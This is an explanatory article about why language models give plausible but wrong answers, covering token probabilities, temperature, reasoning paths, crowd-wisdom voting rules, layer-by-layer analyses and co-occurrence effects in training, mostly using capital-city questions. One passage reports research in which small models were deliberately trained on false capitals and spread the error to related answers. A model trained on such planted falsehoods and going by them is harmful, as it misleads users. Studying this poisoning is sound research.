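# Plausible but wrong answers in language models, and how checking reasoning paths can reject them

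## Candidate answers, plausibility scores and reasoning paths

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", it can answer Sydney, the country's most famous city; Melbourne, Sydney's old rival; or Canberra, the actual capital. Each is a *candidate answer*, meaning any answer a model might give to a question, right or wrong. *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase only for answers that are plausible but incorrect.

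A wrong candidate answer can seem plausible because it is famous or often appears in text near the words of the question. A language model relies on probabilities learned from text, so it can score a famous wrong answer above an obscure right one. Researchers have tried to catch such answers by having the model reason toward an answer several times, or assume an answer is true and reason from it, and then checking whether the results are consistent.

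Current models easily answer the question about Australia's capital. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answers Canberra in one sentence. The question is a useful example because anyone can see which answer is right and why the others seem plausible. Candidate answers are harder to judge when nobody available knows which one is right.

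### From tokens to answers

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

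The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and computes fresh probabilities for the next one. Answering a question is the same operation. After a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, in Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Charles" should come out as very likely, and once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" should become the most probable next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

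P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Charles" and 0.9 to "Darwin" after it, the full name has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a long answer tends to be less probable than a short one with the same meaning.

There is more than one way to pick the token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one, and it yields the same text every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "the" would follow "So long and thanks for" about one time in three. A setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the draw ranges. The program divides every raw score by the temperature before it applies the softmax, which stretches the gaps between scores when the temperature is below one and shrinks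 them when it is above. Jurafsky and Martin's four tokens respond like this:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. Suppose a weak model, asked for the capital of Australia, gave Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1, each as a single token. At temperature 1 it would answer Canberra in about four runs out of ten. At temperature 0.5 Sydney's probability would rise to about 0.6, and greedy decoding would return Sydney every time.

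### Probable, plausible and true

It is easy to run together how probable a string of words is, how plausible an answer seems, and whether the answer is true.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a string's probability reflects both its grammar and its meaning. In their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the sentences being compared meant nearly the same thing. Probability also depends on word choice. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" report the same event, so the two strings split its probability. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a medical prompt that yields 0.45 for "urgent review"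 and 0.15 for "immediate escalation". A rewording with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent answer is still 0.60.

Plausibility is how likely an answer seems to be right. A *plausibility score* expresses this as a number, which researchers either take from a model's probabilities or ask the model to state. In an example from Mozafari and colleagues, New York might score 0.95 as the capital of the United States and Memphis 0.15, though both are wrong.

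String probability corresponds only partly to plausibility. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites a finding by Keller and Lapata that probabilities from a large web corpus had a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's plausibility judgments for common word pairs. Wagner and Abend mention that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that model predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones.

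Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on how often people write it. Canberra would still be Australia's capital if every web page named Sydney instead. Wagner and Abend give two reasons why a model's probability for an answer differs from the chance that the answer is true. The first is that text records what people say, and people can be wrong. A model that matched the opinions of American adults in a 2022 survey would give about one user in ten the answer that the Earth is flat. The second reason comes from training a model to answer well. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a person who wants to guess right as often as possible will guess heads every time. A model trained for the same goal should put nearly all its probability on its best guess, even when that guess has a good chance of being wrong.

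Wagner and Abend prefer to have the model state a probability directly. Dixon trusts stated numbers less, because a printed "70%" may reflect rounding or a habit of following instructions. In Dixon's experiments, probabilities computed from the model's phrases and then calibrated against a known reference did better than the printed ones. On either view, the raw probability of a phrase can't be read as the chance that an answer is right without more work.

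### Reasoning paths

A *reasoning path*, also called a chain of thought, is one series of written steps from a question to an answer. In an example from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the model writes that there are 3 cars in a parking lot already, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, before answering 5. A prompt can request a path or rule one out. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the direct prompt requires a single entity, as concise as possible, while the step-by-step prompt instructs the model to recall the relevant facts carefully before it answers.

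Writing out a reasoning path can help even with a plain fact, such as the capital of a country, though recalling a fact doesn't seem to involve steps as arithmetic does. Every token the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one, so a fact in the path can change the probability of the answer.

A reasoning path about Australia's capital might begin with the six colonies that federated in 1901 and needed a capital. Rivalry between New South Wales and Victoria ruled out both Sydney and Melbourne, as the National Capital Authority explains. Section 125 of the constitution, reproduced by the Parliamentary Education Office, requires the seat of government to be in New South Wales but at least a hundred miles from Sydney, with Parliament sitting at Melbourne in the meantime. This excludes Sydney itself and Melbourne, which is in Victoria. Canberra fits these conditions,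 but that doesn't prove it is the capital, because many other towns in New South Wales are also more than a hundred miles from Sydney. The last step still depends on recall.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, measured the effect of reasoning on three models in which they could switch it on and off. Most of their questions needed no chain of inference. In one set of 1,000, 903 depended on a single fact. They drew up to 100 answers per question and estimated how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised that rate for every model on both sets of questions, and in one case nearly doubled it.

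Part of the gain does not depend on the content of the path. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on the set of 1,000, apparently because the extra tokens allow more computation. Facts in the path added to the gain. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings and arrived at Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that path, removed the one that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model answered Birendra again, whereas with meaningless filler of similar length it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect of related facts *factual priming*.

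A reasoning path can also reach an answer that the model never stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) illustrates this with Oasis's first show. A model could infer that the band played it at the Boardwalk because Oasis formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a famous Manchester club that hosted early gigs by emerging bands. The answer is correct, but the same argument would support any other Manchester club that booked new bands, so the inference still relies on plausibility.

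Reasoning paths can also be wrong. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, responded when asked which city has the Sydney Opera House. The model goes through Australia's major cities, mentions "Sydney, which is the capital", rules Sydney out, and settles on Petersham. The phrase could be defended because Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, but the conclusion is wrong.

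Reasoning paths that contain false facts more often end in wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each path. On the set of 1,000 questions, 41.4 percent of paths with no false facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4 percent of paths with at least one. Hard questions make both kinds of error more likely, which could explain some of that difference, but a gap remained when the researchers compared paths for the same question.

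However, a correct answer can appear alongside false statements. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, a retrained version of the small Qwen model still names Canberra as Australia's capital but says it is the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with over 3 million people. A model's confidence also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle in which the path forks and nothing before the fork indicates the right branch. By the end of training, the models gave high probability to whichever branch they chose, right or wrong.

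### Checking a candidate by its paths

A single reasoning path is therefore weak evidence for its answer. A *path-consistency check* is any test that accepts or rejects a candidate answer based on whether separate reasoning paths, or the candidate's own consequences, agree with it. Some checks compare final answers and favour the one that most of the sampled paths reach. Others compare the steps, so that a candidate loses support when the paths leading to it contradict one another about the facts. A check can also assume the candidate is true and test what follows. For example, Sydney fails as a candidate for Australia's capital because the constitution requires the capital to be at least a hundred miles from Sydney.

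Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2024) use "path-consistency" more narrowly in *Path-Consistency with Prefix Enhancement for Efficient Inference in LLMs*, as the name of a method that reuses promising opening steps from earlier paths to reduce the computation needed for sampling.

All these checks assume that a right answer has more independent support than a wrong one. Wang and colleagues hypothesized a version of this, in which correct reasoning paths, even varied ones, agree more on the final answer than incorrect paths do. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that incorrect paths are likely to differ from one another and end in random errors. This is plausible for arithmetic, where many mistakes are possible and they tend to produce different numbers.

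The assumption is much less obvious for the capital of Australia, because there are few serious candidates and the most likely mistake is the same each time. A model that links capitals with famous cities can reach Sydney by ten differently worded paths that all rest on that one association. The following sections test how far the assumption holds, and for what kinds of question.

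## Capital-city questions asked of people and of models

Questions with short, settled answers, such as those about capital cities, make it easiest to test whether right answers attract more independent support than wrong ones. Every American state and nearly every country has exactly one capital, which anyone can look up. A program can mark thousands of replies by matching a word or two of text.

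Capital-city questions also often have a plausible wrong answer, because many governments sit in a smaller city than the best-known one, such as Springfield rather than Chicago, Sacramento rather than Los Angeles, or Ottawa rather than Toronto. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Illinois might reasonably guess Chicago, since naming the biggest city works for France, Britain and Japan. Where it doesn't work, everyone who guesses this way gives the same wrong answer.

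*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) draws the wrong options for its capital questions from the country's largest other cities, the capitals of its neighbours, names with similar spelling and cities that people often mistake for the capital. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 prompts that name a city other than the capital, such as one asking for the capital of the state containing Los Angeles, where a model has to identify California before it can answer Sacramento.

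### Philadelphia and Columbia

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tested people on such questions. They wrote one statement for each of the 50 American states, always naming the state's most populous city as its capital. The first was "Birmingham is the capital of Alabama", which is false. Three groups marked each statement true or false: 51 business students at MIT, 32 students at Princeton and 33 other members of the MIT community. Everyone also estimated what percentage of the participants would answer "true". The third group also rated their confidence in each answer, from 50 percent for a coin toss to 100 percent for certainty.

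Voting gives the right answer for South Carolina, where most people agreed that Columbia is the capital. It gives the wrong answer for Pennsylvania, because most people agreed that the capital is Philadelphia when it is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues suggest that the majority remembered only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city, while the minority probably had the name Harrisburg as further evidence.

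Counting votes does not capture that difference. Thirty people who all rely on Philadelphia's fame cast thirty votes, though they share a single piece of evidence.

The usual remedy is to give confident people's votes more weight. This produces the right answer only if the people who know it are much more confident than the people who are guessing. On both statements, "yes" and "no" voters reported roughly similar confidence, so a weighted vote still wrongly chose Philadelphia as the capital.

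People who accepted Philadelphia thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who rejected it expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they could see how tempting the mistake was. Both groups therefore predicted a large "yes" vote, and the actual "yes" majority was smaller than they predicted. For Columbia, the "yes" vote was larger than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues turned this into a rule that selects what they call the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For Philadelphia it is "no", and for Columbia it is "yes".

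### Why votes and confidence are not enough

The argument for the rule starts with two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. Most people would say "yes" in either world, but more would say so if Philadelphia were the capital. Prelec and colleagues represent each world by a biased coin and each voter's answer by one toss. Suppose the coin for the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, comes up "yes" 60 percent of the time, and the coin for the other world does so 90 percent of the time.

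The voters know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60 and 90 percent. The actual "yes" vote is near 60 percent, below the predictions, which makes "no" surprisingly popular. A majority vote would give "yes" in both worlds.

Prelec and colleagues prove that no formula can get the same result from votes and confidences alone. Their proof uses two examples with ideally rational voters. Each voter starts with a prior, which is the probability of "yes" given common knowledge, and updates it based on one private coin toss.

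| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | no | yes |
| Prior probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting "yes" if "yes" is right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting "yes" if "no" is right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Actual share voting "yes"** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Confidence of "yes" voters** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Confidence of "no" voters** | **5/6** | **5/6** |
| "Yes" voters' prediction of the "yes" share | 6/7 | 1/2 |
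| "No" voters' prediction of the "yes" share | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |

The confidences follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior for each world by the chance of the voter's toss in that world. For a "yes" voter on Philadelphia, the world where "yes" is right gets 7/12 × 20/21 = 5/9, and the world where "no" is right gets 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/18. The first is twice the second, so the voter is 2/3 confident in "yes". The voter predicts the vote by averaging the chances of a "yes" toss in the two worlds, weighted by those confidences, which gives 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

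The rows in bold are identical in the two columns, so an analyst who sees only votes and confidences must give the same verdict on both questions, although the right answers differ. A more general theorem covers any number of answers. For any pattern of votes and confidences, and any choice of answer, there is a prior and a set of coins under which that answer is right and ideal voters produce exactly that pattern. Confidence mixes private evidence with the prior, and the analyst can't tell how much came from each.

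The two cases differ in how many "yes" votes people predicted. In both, 67 percent voted "yes", but voters expected 81 percent for Philadelphia and 42 percent for Columbia.

The proof that the rule works for two answers has two steps. First, people tend to vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, so the right answer gets more votes in the actual world than it would in a world where it was wrong. Second, anyone who is unsure which world they are in predicts a vote share between these two, which is lower than the actual share. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore too low, unless everyone votes for it.

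With three or more answers, several of them can beat their predictions, and the simple rule no longer picks a single winner. Prelec and colleagues then give each answer *k* a corrected score:

score(k) = votes for k × sum over all answers i of (share for i that k's voters predict ÷ share for k that i's voters predict)

The correction raises an answer's score when its supporters expect many people to disagree with them, but the other side expects almost no one to choose that answer. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + 1/7 ÷ 5/7) = 0.8, and "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + 5/7 ÷ 1/7) = 2. For Columbia, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0.5. The theorem assumes that people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than people who vote for something else.

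### How the rule did with real people

The surprisingly popular rule made 48 percent fewer errors than a majority vote on the state capitals. Prelec and colleagues also tried it on 80 general-knowledge statements, 80 images of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of 90 artworks, which both art professionals and laypeople estimated. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than the majority vote over all 490 items.

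Where the researchers measured confidence, the rule made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2 percent fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but this second difference could plausibly be due to chance.

General knowledge gave the weakest result, an improvement of 14 percent over the majority. The 39 people in that study came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They predicted a near-even vote (40 to 60 percent) on 81 percent of the items, compared with 22 percent in the other studies. If people can't guess what others think and predict fifty-fifty, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer. The economist Aurelien Baillon raised this as a practical weakness in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*.

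The state-capital questions also suited the rule because somebody in a group of students at MIT or Princeton is likely to know about Harrisburg. The rule can give more weight to a well-informed minority, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has, and Prelec and colleagues say that it finds only the best answer in light of the available evidence. When the question is whether a statement naming Philadelphia as the capital is true or false, the rule rejects Philadelphia but leaves open whether the answer is Harrisburg, Pittsburgh or Scranton.

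An ordinary majority is still informative when it is large. In simulations with ideal voters, an answer with 90 percent of the votes was right about 90 percent of the time, while one with 55 percent did little better than chance. Adding voters would not fix these errors, because they come from questions like the one about Philadelphia, where the wrong answer would win a majority in a sample of any size. Researchers have since asked language models for both an answer and a prediction of other people's answers. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a user tells a model that Erdenet is Mongolia's capital, and the model still answers Ulaanbaatar, then predicts how other people would vote.

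### Reading a model's preference layer by layer

A split vote shows how strongly a wrong answer competes with the right one, but a single reply of "Springfield" from a model doesn't show whether Chicago came close. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for this competition inside the model as it computes a single token.

The researchers compiled 62 items, 22 about countries and 40 about American states. Each item pairs the capital with one wrong city. In 42 of them, the wrong city is the most populous in its country or state, as Chicago is in Illinois. In the other 20, the wrong city is not a serious rival to the capital, as with Marseille and Paris. They gave unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Illinois is" to 18 open models, ranging from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama-3.1 with 405 billion. All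 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants.

A model of this type, called a transformer, computes in a stack of *layers*. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the largest Llama-3.1 has 126. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, adjusts it and passes it on. After the last layer, an output step turns the list into the raw token scores, or *logits*, and then turns those scores into probabilities.

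The *logit lens* applies that output step early. It converts the list of numbers after, say, layer 20 into probabilities, which show roughly what the model would answer if the computation stopped there. The reading is rough because training fits the output step to the final layer, not the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a *tuned lens*, which first learns a correction for each layer, on the models for which one was available, and found similar results.

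At each layer they compared the first token of the capital's name with the first token of the rival's:

D = log P(capital) − log P(rival)

D is positive when the capital is more probable than the rival and negative when it is less probable. A value of −2 means the rival is about seven times as probable as the capital.

Two measures summarise how D moves through the layers. *Change of mind* records how far the model moves away from its strongest preference for the rival. If D never goes below zero, the measure is zero. Otherwise it is the distance from the lowest value of D up to the final value, with any final value above zero counted as zero. *Time to decision* is the layer from which the capital stays ahead until the end, or the last layer if the capital never gets there. Here are three invented models with six layers each:

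| | D at layers 1 to 6 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival throughout | −0.4, −0.9, −1.3, −1.6, −1.9, −2.1 | 0 | 6 |
| Rival, then capital | −0.2, −1.1, −2.0, −0.6, 0.7, 1.6 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Capital throughout | 0.1, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the lowest value is −2.0 and the final value is positive, so the change of mind is 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0. The first and third models both score zero, one because it stays wrong and the other because it is never wrong, and only the time to decision distinguishes them. A model can also score above zero without reaching the right answer. If D fell to −2.0 and recovered to −0.5, the change of mind would be 1.5, but the output would still be Chicago.

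Three real models behaved much like the three rows. On items with a famous rival, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the rival throughout. The mid-sized OLMo-2 13B preferred the rival in its intermediate layers and the capital in its later ones. The largest Llama-3.1 preferred the capital throughout. On items without a serious rival, all three preferred the capital at every stage.

Across the 18 models, both measures were generally higher when there was a famous rival. A rival delayed larger models less, and the largest models settled on the right answer earliest. Mid-sized models had the highest change-of-mind scores both with and without a famous rival, so fame can't fully explain what happens in their middle layers.

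OLMo-2 correctly answers "Springfield", but someone checking only that answer couldn't tell that Chicago was ahead halfway through the computation. No stage of GPT-2's computation favours the capital, so taking more samples or stopping at a different layer would mostly produce more votes for the rival city.

### The same questions at a keyboard

Hu and colleagues also gave people the 42 items with a famous rival. In one task, 56 American native speakers of English typed the capital while software recorded every keystroke. They promised not to use a search engine or an AI system, and their pay didn't depend on being right. The keystrokes give a rough measure of hesitation: how long a person waited before starting the final answer, how often they pressed backspace, and how many keys they pressed compared with the length of their submitted answer. They can also show traces of the rival, as when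 somebody types "Chi", deletes it and writes "Springfield".

In a second task, 41 people saw the capital and the rival side by side and chose one by pressing a key. The models got matching prompts that named the two cities in both orders before asking for the capital, so that the order could not favour either city.

The researchers then tested whether measures from a model's layers help predict people's behaviour. For each model, they fitted a statistical baseline using only the final layer's output, such as the probability of the capital, then added the layer measures one at a time. In many cases the added measure improved the prediction of people's accuracy, response times or typing. The same held for other questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish.

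Larger models did not always predict human behaviour better. They did on the task with two options, but on the typing task the gains shrank as models grew.

This suggests that the same items are hard for people and for models, but it doesn't show that both go through the same steps, since a capital that seldom appears in print would be hard for either to recall. The human data also cover only items with a rival answer, so they can't show how much longer people take to answer for Illinois than for France.

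### Reasoning away from the right answer

All of this concerns answers that a model gives immediately. Writing out a reasoning path lets the model recall more facts, which helps on average, as Gekhman and colleagues found. On a capital question, it can also give the model more chances to choose the rival city.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose unmarked-fork puzzle appears in the previous section, also found that the first word of a reasoning path can affect the kind of path that follows. They studied small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of two larger DeepSeek models. One of the larger models writes short, direct solutions, and the other writes long ones that double back with words like "wait". The small models had learned both styles. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the model tended to double back, while openings such as "To" led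 to a short, direct path.

They compared the openings on arithmetic in an unusual number base and on CapitalQA, a set of simple questions such as what the capital of France is. Doubling back raised performance on the arithmetic by up to 60 percent. On CapitalQA, the models did better with short, direct reasoning but tended to write longer reasoning by default.

In two transcripts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answers a question about the capital of Greece. When its reasoning begins with "The", the model names Athens immediately, adds a muddled remark about Athens being the capital of "the island of Greece", and gives Athens as its final answer.

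When the reasoning begins with "Okay", the model lists Athens and Thessaloniki as possibilities and soon writes that it remembers Athens as the capital. It then raises the possibility that Thessaloniki is "another capital" and alternates between the two cities for several paragraphs. It places Thessaloniki in the south of Greece, then gives a nickname that the capital supposedly owes to its position in the north, and later calls Thessaloniki the capital of an island that doesn't exist. It writes that people sometimes call Athens the capital and that others say Thessaloniki. Its final answer is Thessaloniki.

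In one of the arithmetic transcripts, a larger model with 8 billion parameters has to add 66 and 50 in base 7. Its default reasoning gives 116, which is wrong. When its response starts with "Okay", it converts both numbers to decimal, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146. It then adds the original numbers digit by digit and gets 146 again, a check that could have exposed a mistake in the first method. By contrast, the model in the Greek example has no second way to reach the answer. Each time it returns to the question, it relies on the same weak memory, and what it has already written about Thessaloniki becomes part of the input for the next sentence.

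Nguyen and colleagues randomly sampled these answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a single transcript doesn't show how often the model makes the mistake. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, the source of the Opera House example, gives a better idea of the rates. In that example, a 7-billion-parameter model writes near the start that it is "pretty sure" the Opera House isn't in Sydney. It then supports Petersham with a vague memory of news pictures and a shopping centre it places nearby. The model rejected the right answer before giving any reason, and none of the reasons it then gave tests the claim.

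The question belongs to a set of 422 very easy ones in English and Chinese, which four ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had answered correctly in 30 tries out of 30. The researchers then gave the set to 28 reasoning models, five times each:

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right all five times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.2% | 85.8% |
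| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |

On knowledge questions alone, the 1.5B model scored 75.2 percent. It is the same model that wrote the two transcripts about Greece.

The paper suggests that training for long reasoning may make a model forget facts. That may be true of some models, but Qwen3-1.7B is nearly as small, also reasons at length, and answers almost every question correctly. So neither small size nor long reasoning is enough to cause the failure. The four ordinary models also had an advantage, because the researchers kept only questions that those four always got right.

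When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the right answer had sometimes already appeared in their reasoning, as Athens did. In these cases the model chose the wrong candidate, and a check on the reasoning might still recover the right one.

### What is history and what still goes wrong

Capital questions about well-known countries are no longer hard for models of reasonable size. In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024), an ordinary Llama-2 model correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, and so did a copy that the researchers had deliberately trained on false claims about the climate. In *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), three open models answered 196 capital questions about 49 pairs of countries. Llama and Gemma got all of them right, and Qwen missed one.

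Small models are the clearest exception, as the transcripts about Greece and the Opera House show. Small models matter because people run them on phones and laptops, and researchers use them for experiments that would cost too much on large models.

Models also make mistakes about the capitals of little-known countries. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, needed models that could place capitals in the right countries, so they first tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 183 pairs of country and capital. They asked each model to complete a sentence saying where the city is. For 20 of the cities, at least one model failed to name the expected country. Some of these failures came from ambiguous names rather than ignorance. Several models, for example, took Georgetown to be the university in Washington instead of the capital of Guyana. Here too, the models chose something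 famous over the capital, but it wasn't a rival city in the same country.

A model may also have learned a capital and still fail to produce it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained a model on capitals only in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" and then asked for them in 16 other ways. These are some of the results, averaged over eight training runs:

| Text to complete | Right capital |
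|---|---|
| - Capital of X: | 0% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% |
| The seat of government of X is | 35.9% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% |
| Indeed, the capital of X is | 99.5% |

Recall was nearly perfect when the request ended in the same words as the training sentence and mostly failed otherwise. A large model's training data gives the capital of France in countless different sentences, so the model has little trouble with the wording of the question, but the data may give the capital of a small country in only a few. Rephrasing the question is therefore an easy first check, although a wrong answer to one wording may show only that the wording was unfamiliar.

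Capitals that have moved cause a different problem, because the wrong answer used to be right. Lagos was the capital of Nigeria until 1991, when Abuja replaced it, and text written before then still names Lagos. That text was accurate when it was written, so a filter for false statements would not remove it. If a country moves its capital after a model's training ends, all the model's training text about the capital names the old city. Every reasoning path that relies on the model's memory will then tend to reach the same wrong answer.

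*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows how learning a false capital can lead a model to give other wrong answers. The researchers trained three small models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, on false capitals. They then asked for the currency or continent of a country's capital without naming the city. The models gave the false city's currency or continent on 1 of 231 questions when asked for only the answer, and on 63 when asked to name the capital first.

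Naming the capital first is a short reasoning path, and here it made the answers worse. It also exposed the error, because the answer reached through the capital disagreed with the direct answer, and they can't both be right. The correct direct answers don't show that the models had resisted the false capitals, since a model can recall a country's currency without recalling its capital.

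## Why training makes some wrong answers likely

The small models that gave the wrong currency or continent had learned false capitals from false sentences. A model can also learn to give a wrong capital when every sentence in its training text is true. Training has two stages, and both can make a wrong answer more likely. In *pretraining*, a program adjusts the model's parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to each next word in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers and scores for the model's own answers.

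### Names that appear together

In *GPT as a Monte Carlo Language Tree*, Ning, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of GPT-Neo, an early open model, for the capital of Canada. Both versions, one with 125 million parameters and the other with 2.7 billion, answered Toronto.

Training can make a model likely to name Toronto as Canada's capital even if no one has written that it is. Toronto is Canada's largest city, so text about Canada mentions it often. It is also the capital of Ontario, so it appears near the word "capital" in accurate sentences. A model that has learned only that "Toronto" often appears near "Canada", a pattern called *co-occurrence*, predicts text better than one that hasn't. Learning how the two names are related improves its predictions only in the few sentences that depend on the relation.

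Ning and colleagues also compared models in this family with the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection used to train them. In the Pile, "you" follows an opening "If" 44 percent of the time, and the model's probability for it was 45 percent. They believe the same dependence on frequency produced the Toronto answer, but they didn't test this by changing the text.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured the effect across 41 kinds of fact, such as capitals and places of birth. They used the GPT-Neo models and the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they counted how many documents in the Pile mention both the subject and a possible answer. These are some of GPT-J's mistakes, with the counts in brackets:

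| Question | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |

In 38 percent of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one. This share rose to 95 percent for the rarest facts, where the right answer appears in only about 1 percent of the documents that mention the subject. Part of that rise is expected, since almost any wrong answer will be more common than a right answer that hardly ever appears. A better sign of bias is that GPT-J's wrong answers about these rarest facts appeared, on average, in 26 percent of the subject's documents. Wrong answers picked at random would rarely be that common. Still, 62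 percent of all failures don't fit the pattern, so co-occurrence can't be the only cause.

Co-occurrence also often points to the right answer. When Kang and Choi limited the choices to answers of the right kind, picking the one that appeared most often with the subject was right about 60 percent of the time, which matched GPT-J's accuracy. Larger models were more accurate overall, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on facts whose subject and answer seldom appear together. For those two models, the Pile was only a stand-in for their training data, which OpenAI hasn't published.

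*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this kind of mistake as a problem of inference, in which the frequencies in the training text act as a prior and the wording of the question supplies evidence. Kang and Choi illustrate their idea with invented counts for Canada, in which 246 documents mention Toronto and 19 mention Ottawa. If the prior is proportional to those counts, Toronto starts ahead by about 13 to 1. The model gives the right answer only if the word "capital" favours Ottawa by more than that.

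### Learning a pairing without the relation

Counting how often words appear together in existing text can't show whether a model has learned how two things are related or only that their names appear together, because the names of related things usually do appear together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) separated the two by using invented facts, for example: the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion.

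The researchers trained copies of the same model on two kinds of text. One stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings, while the other gave it only through a clue. In their example with real cities, the text says that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. All three cities appear with France equally often, so the model can't tell which is the capital from how often each appears with France.

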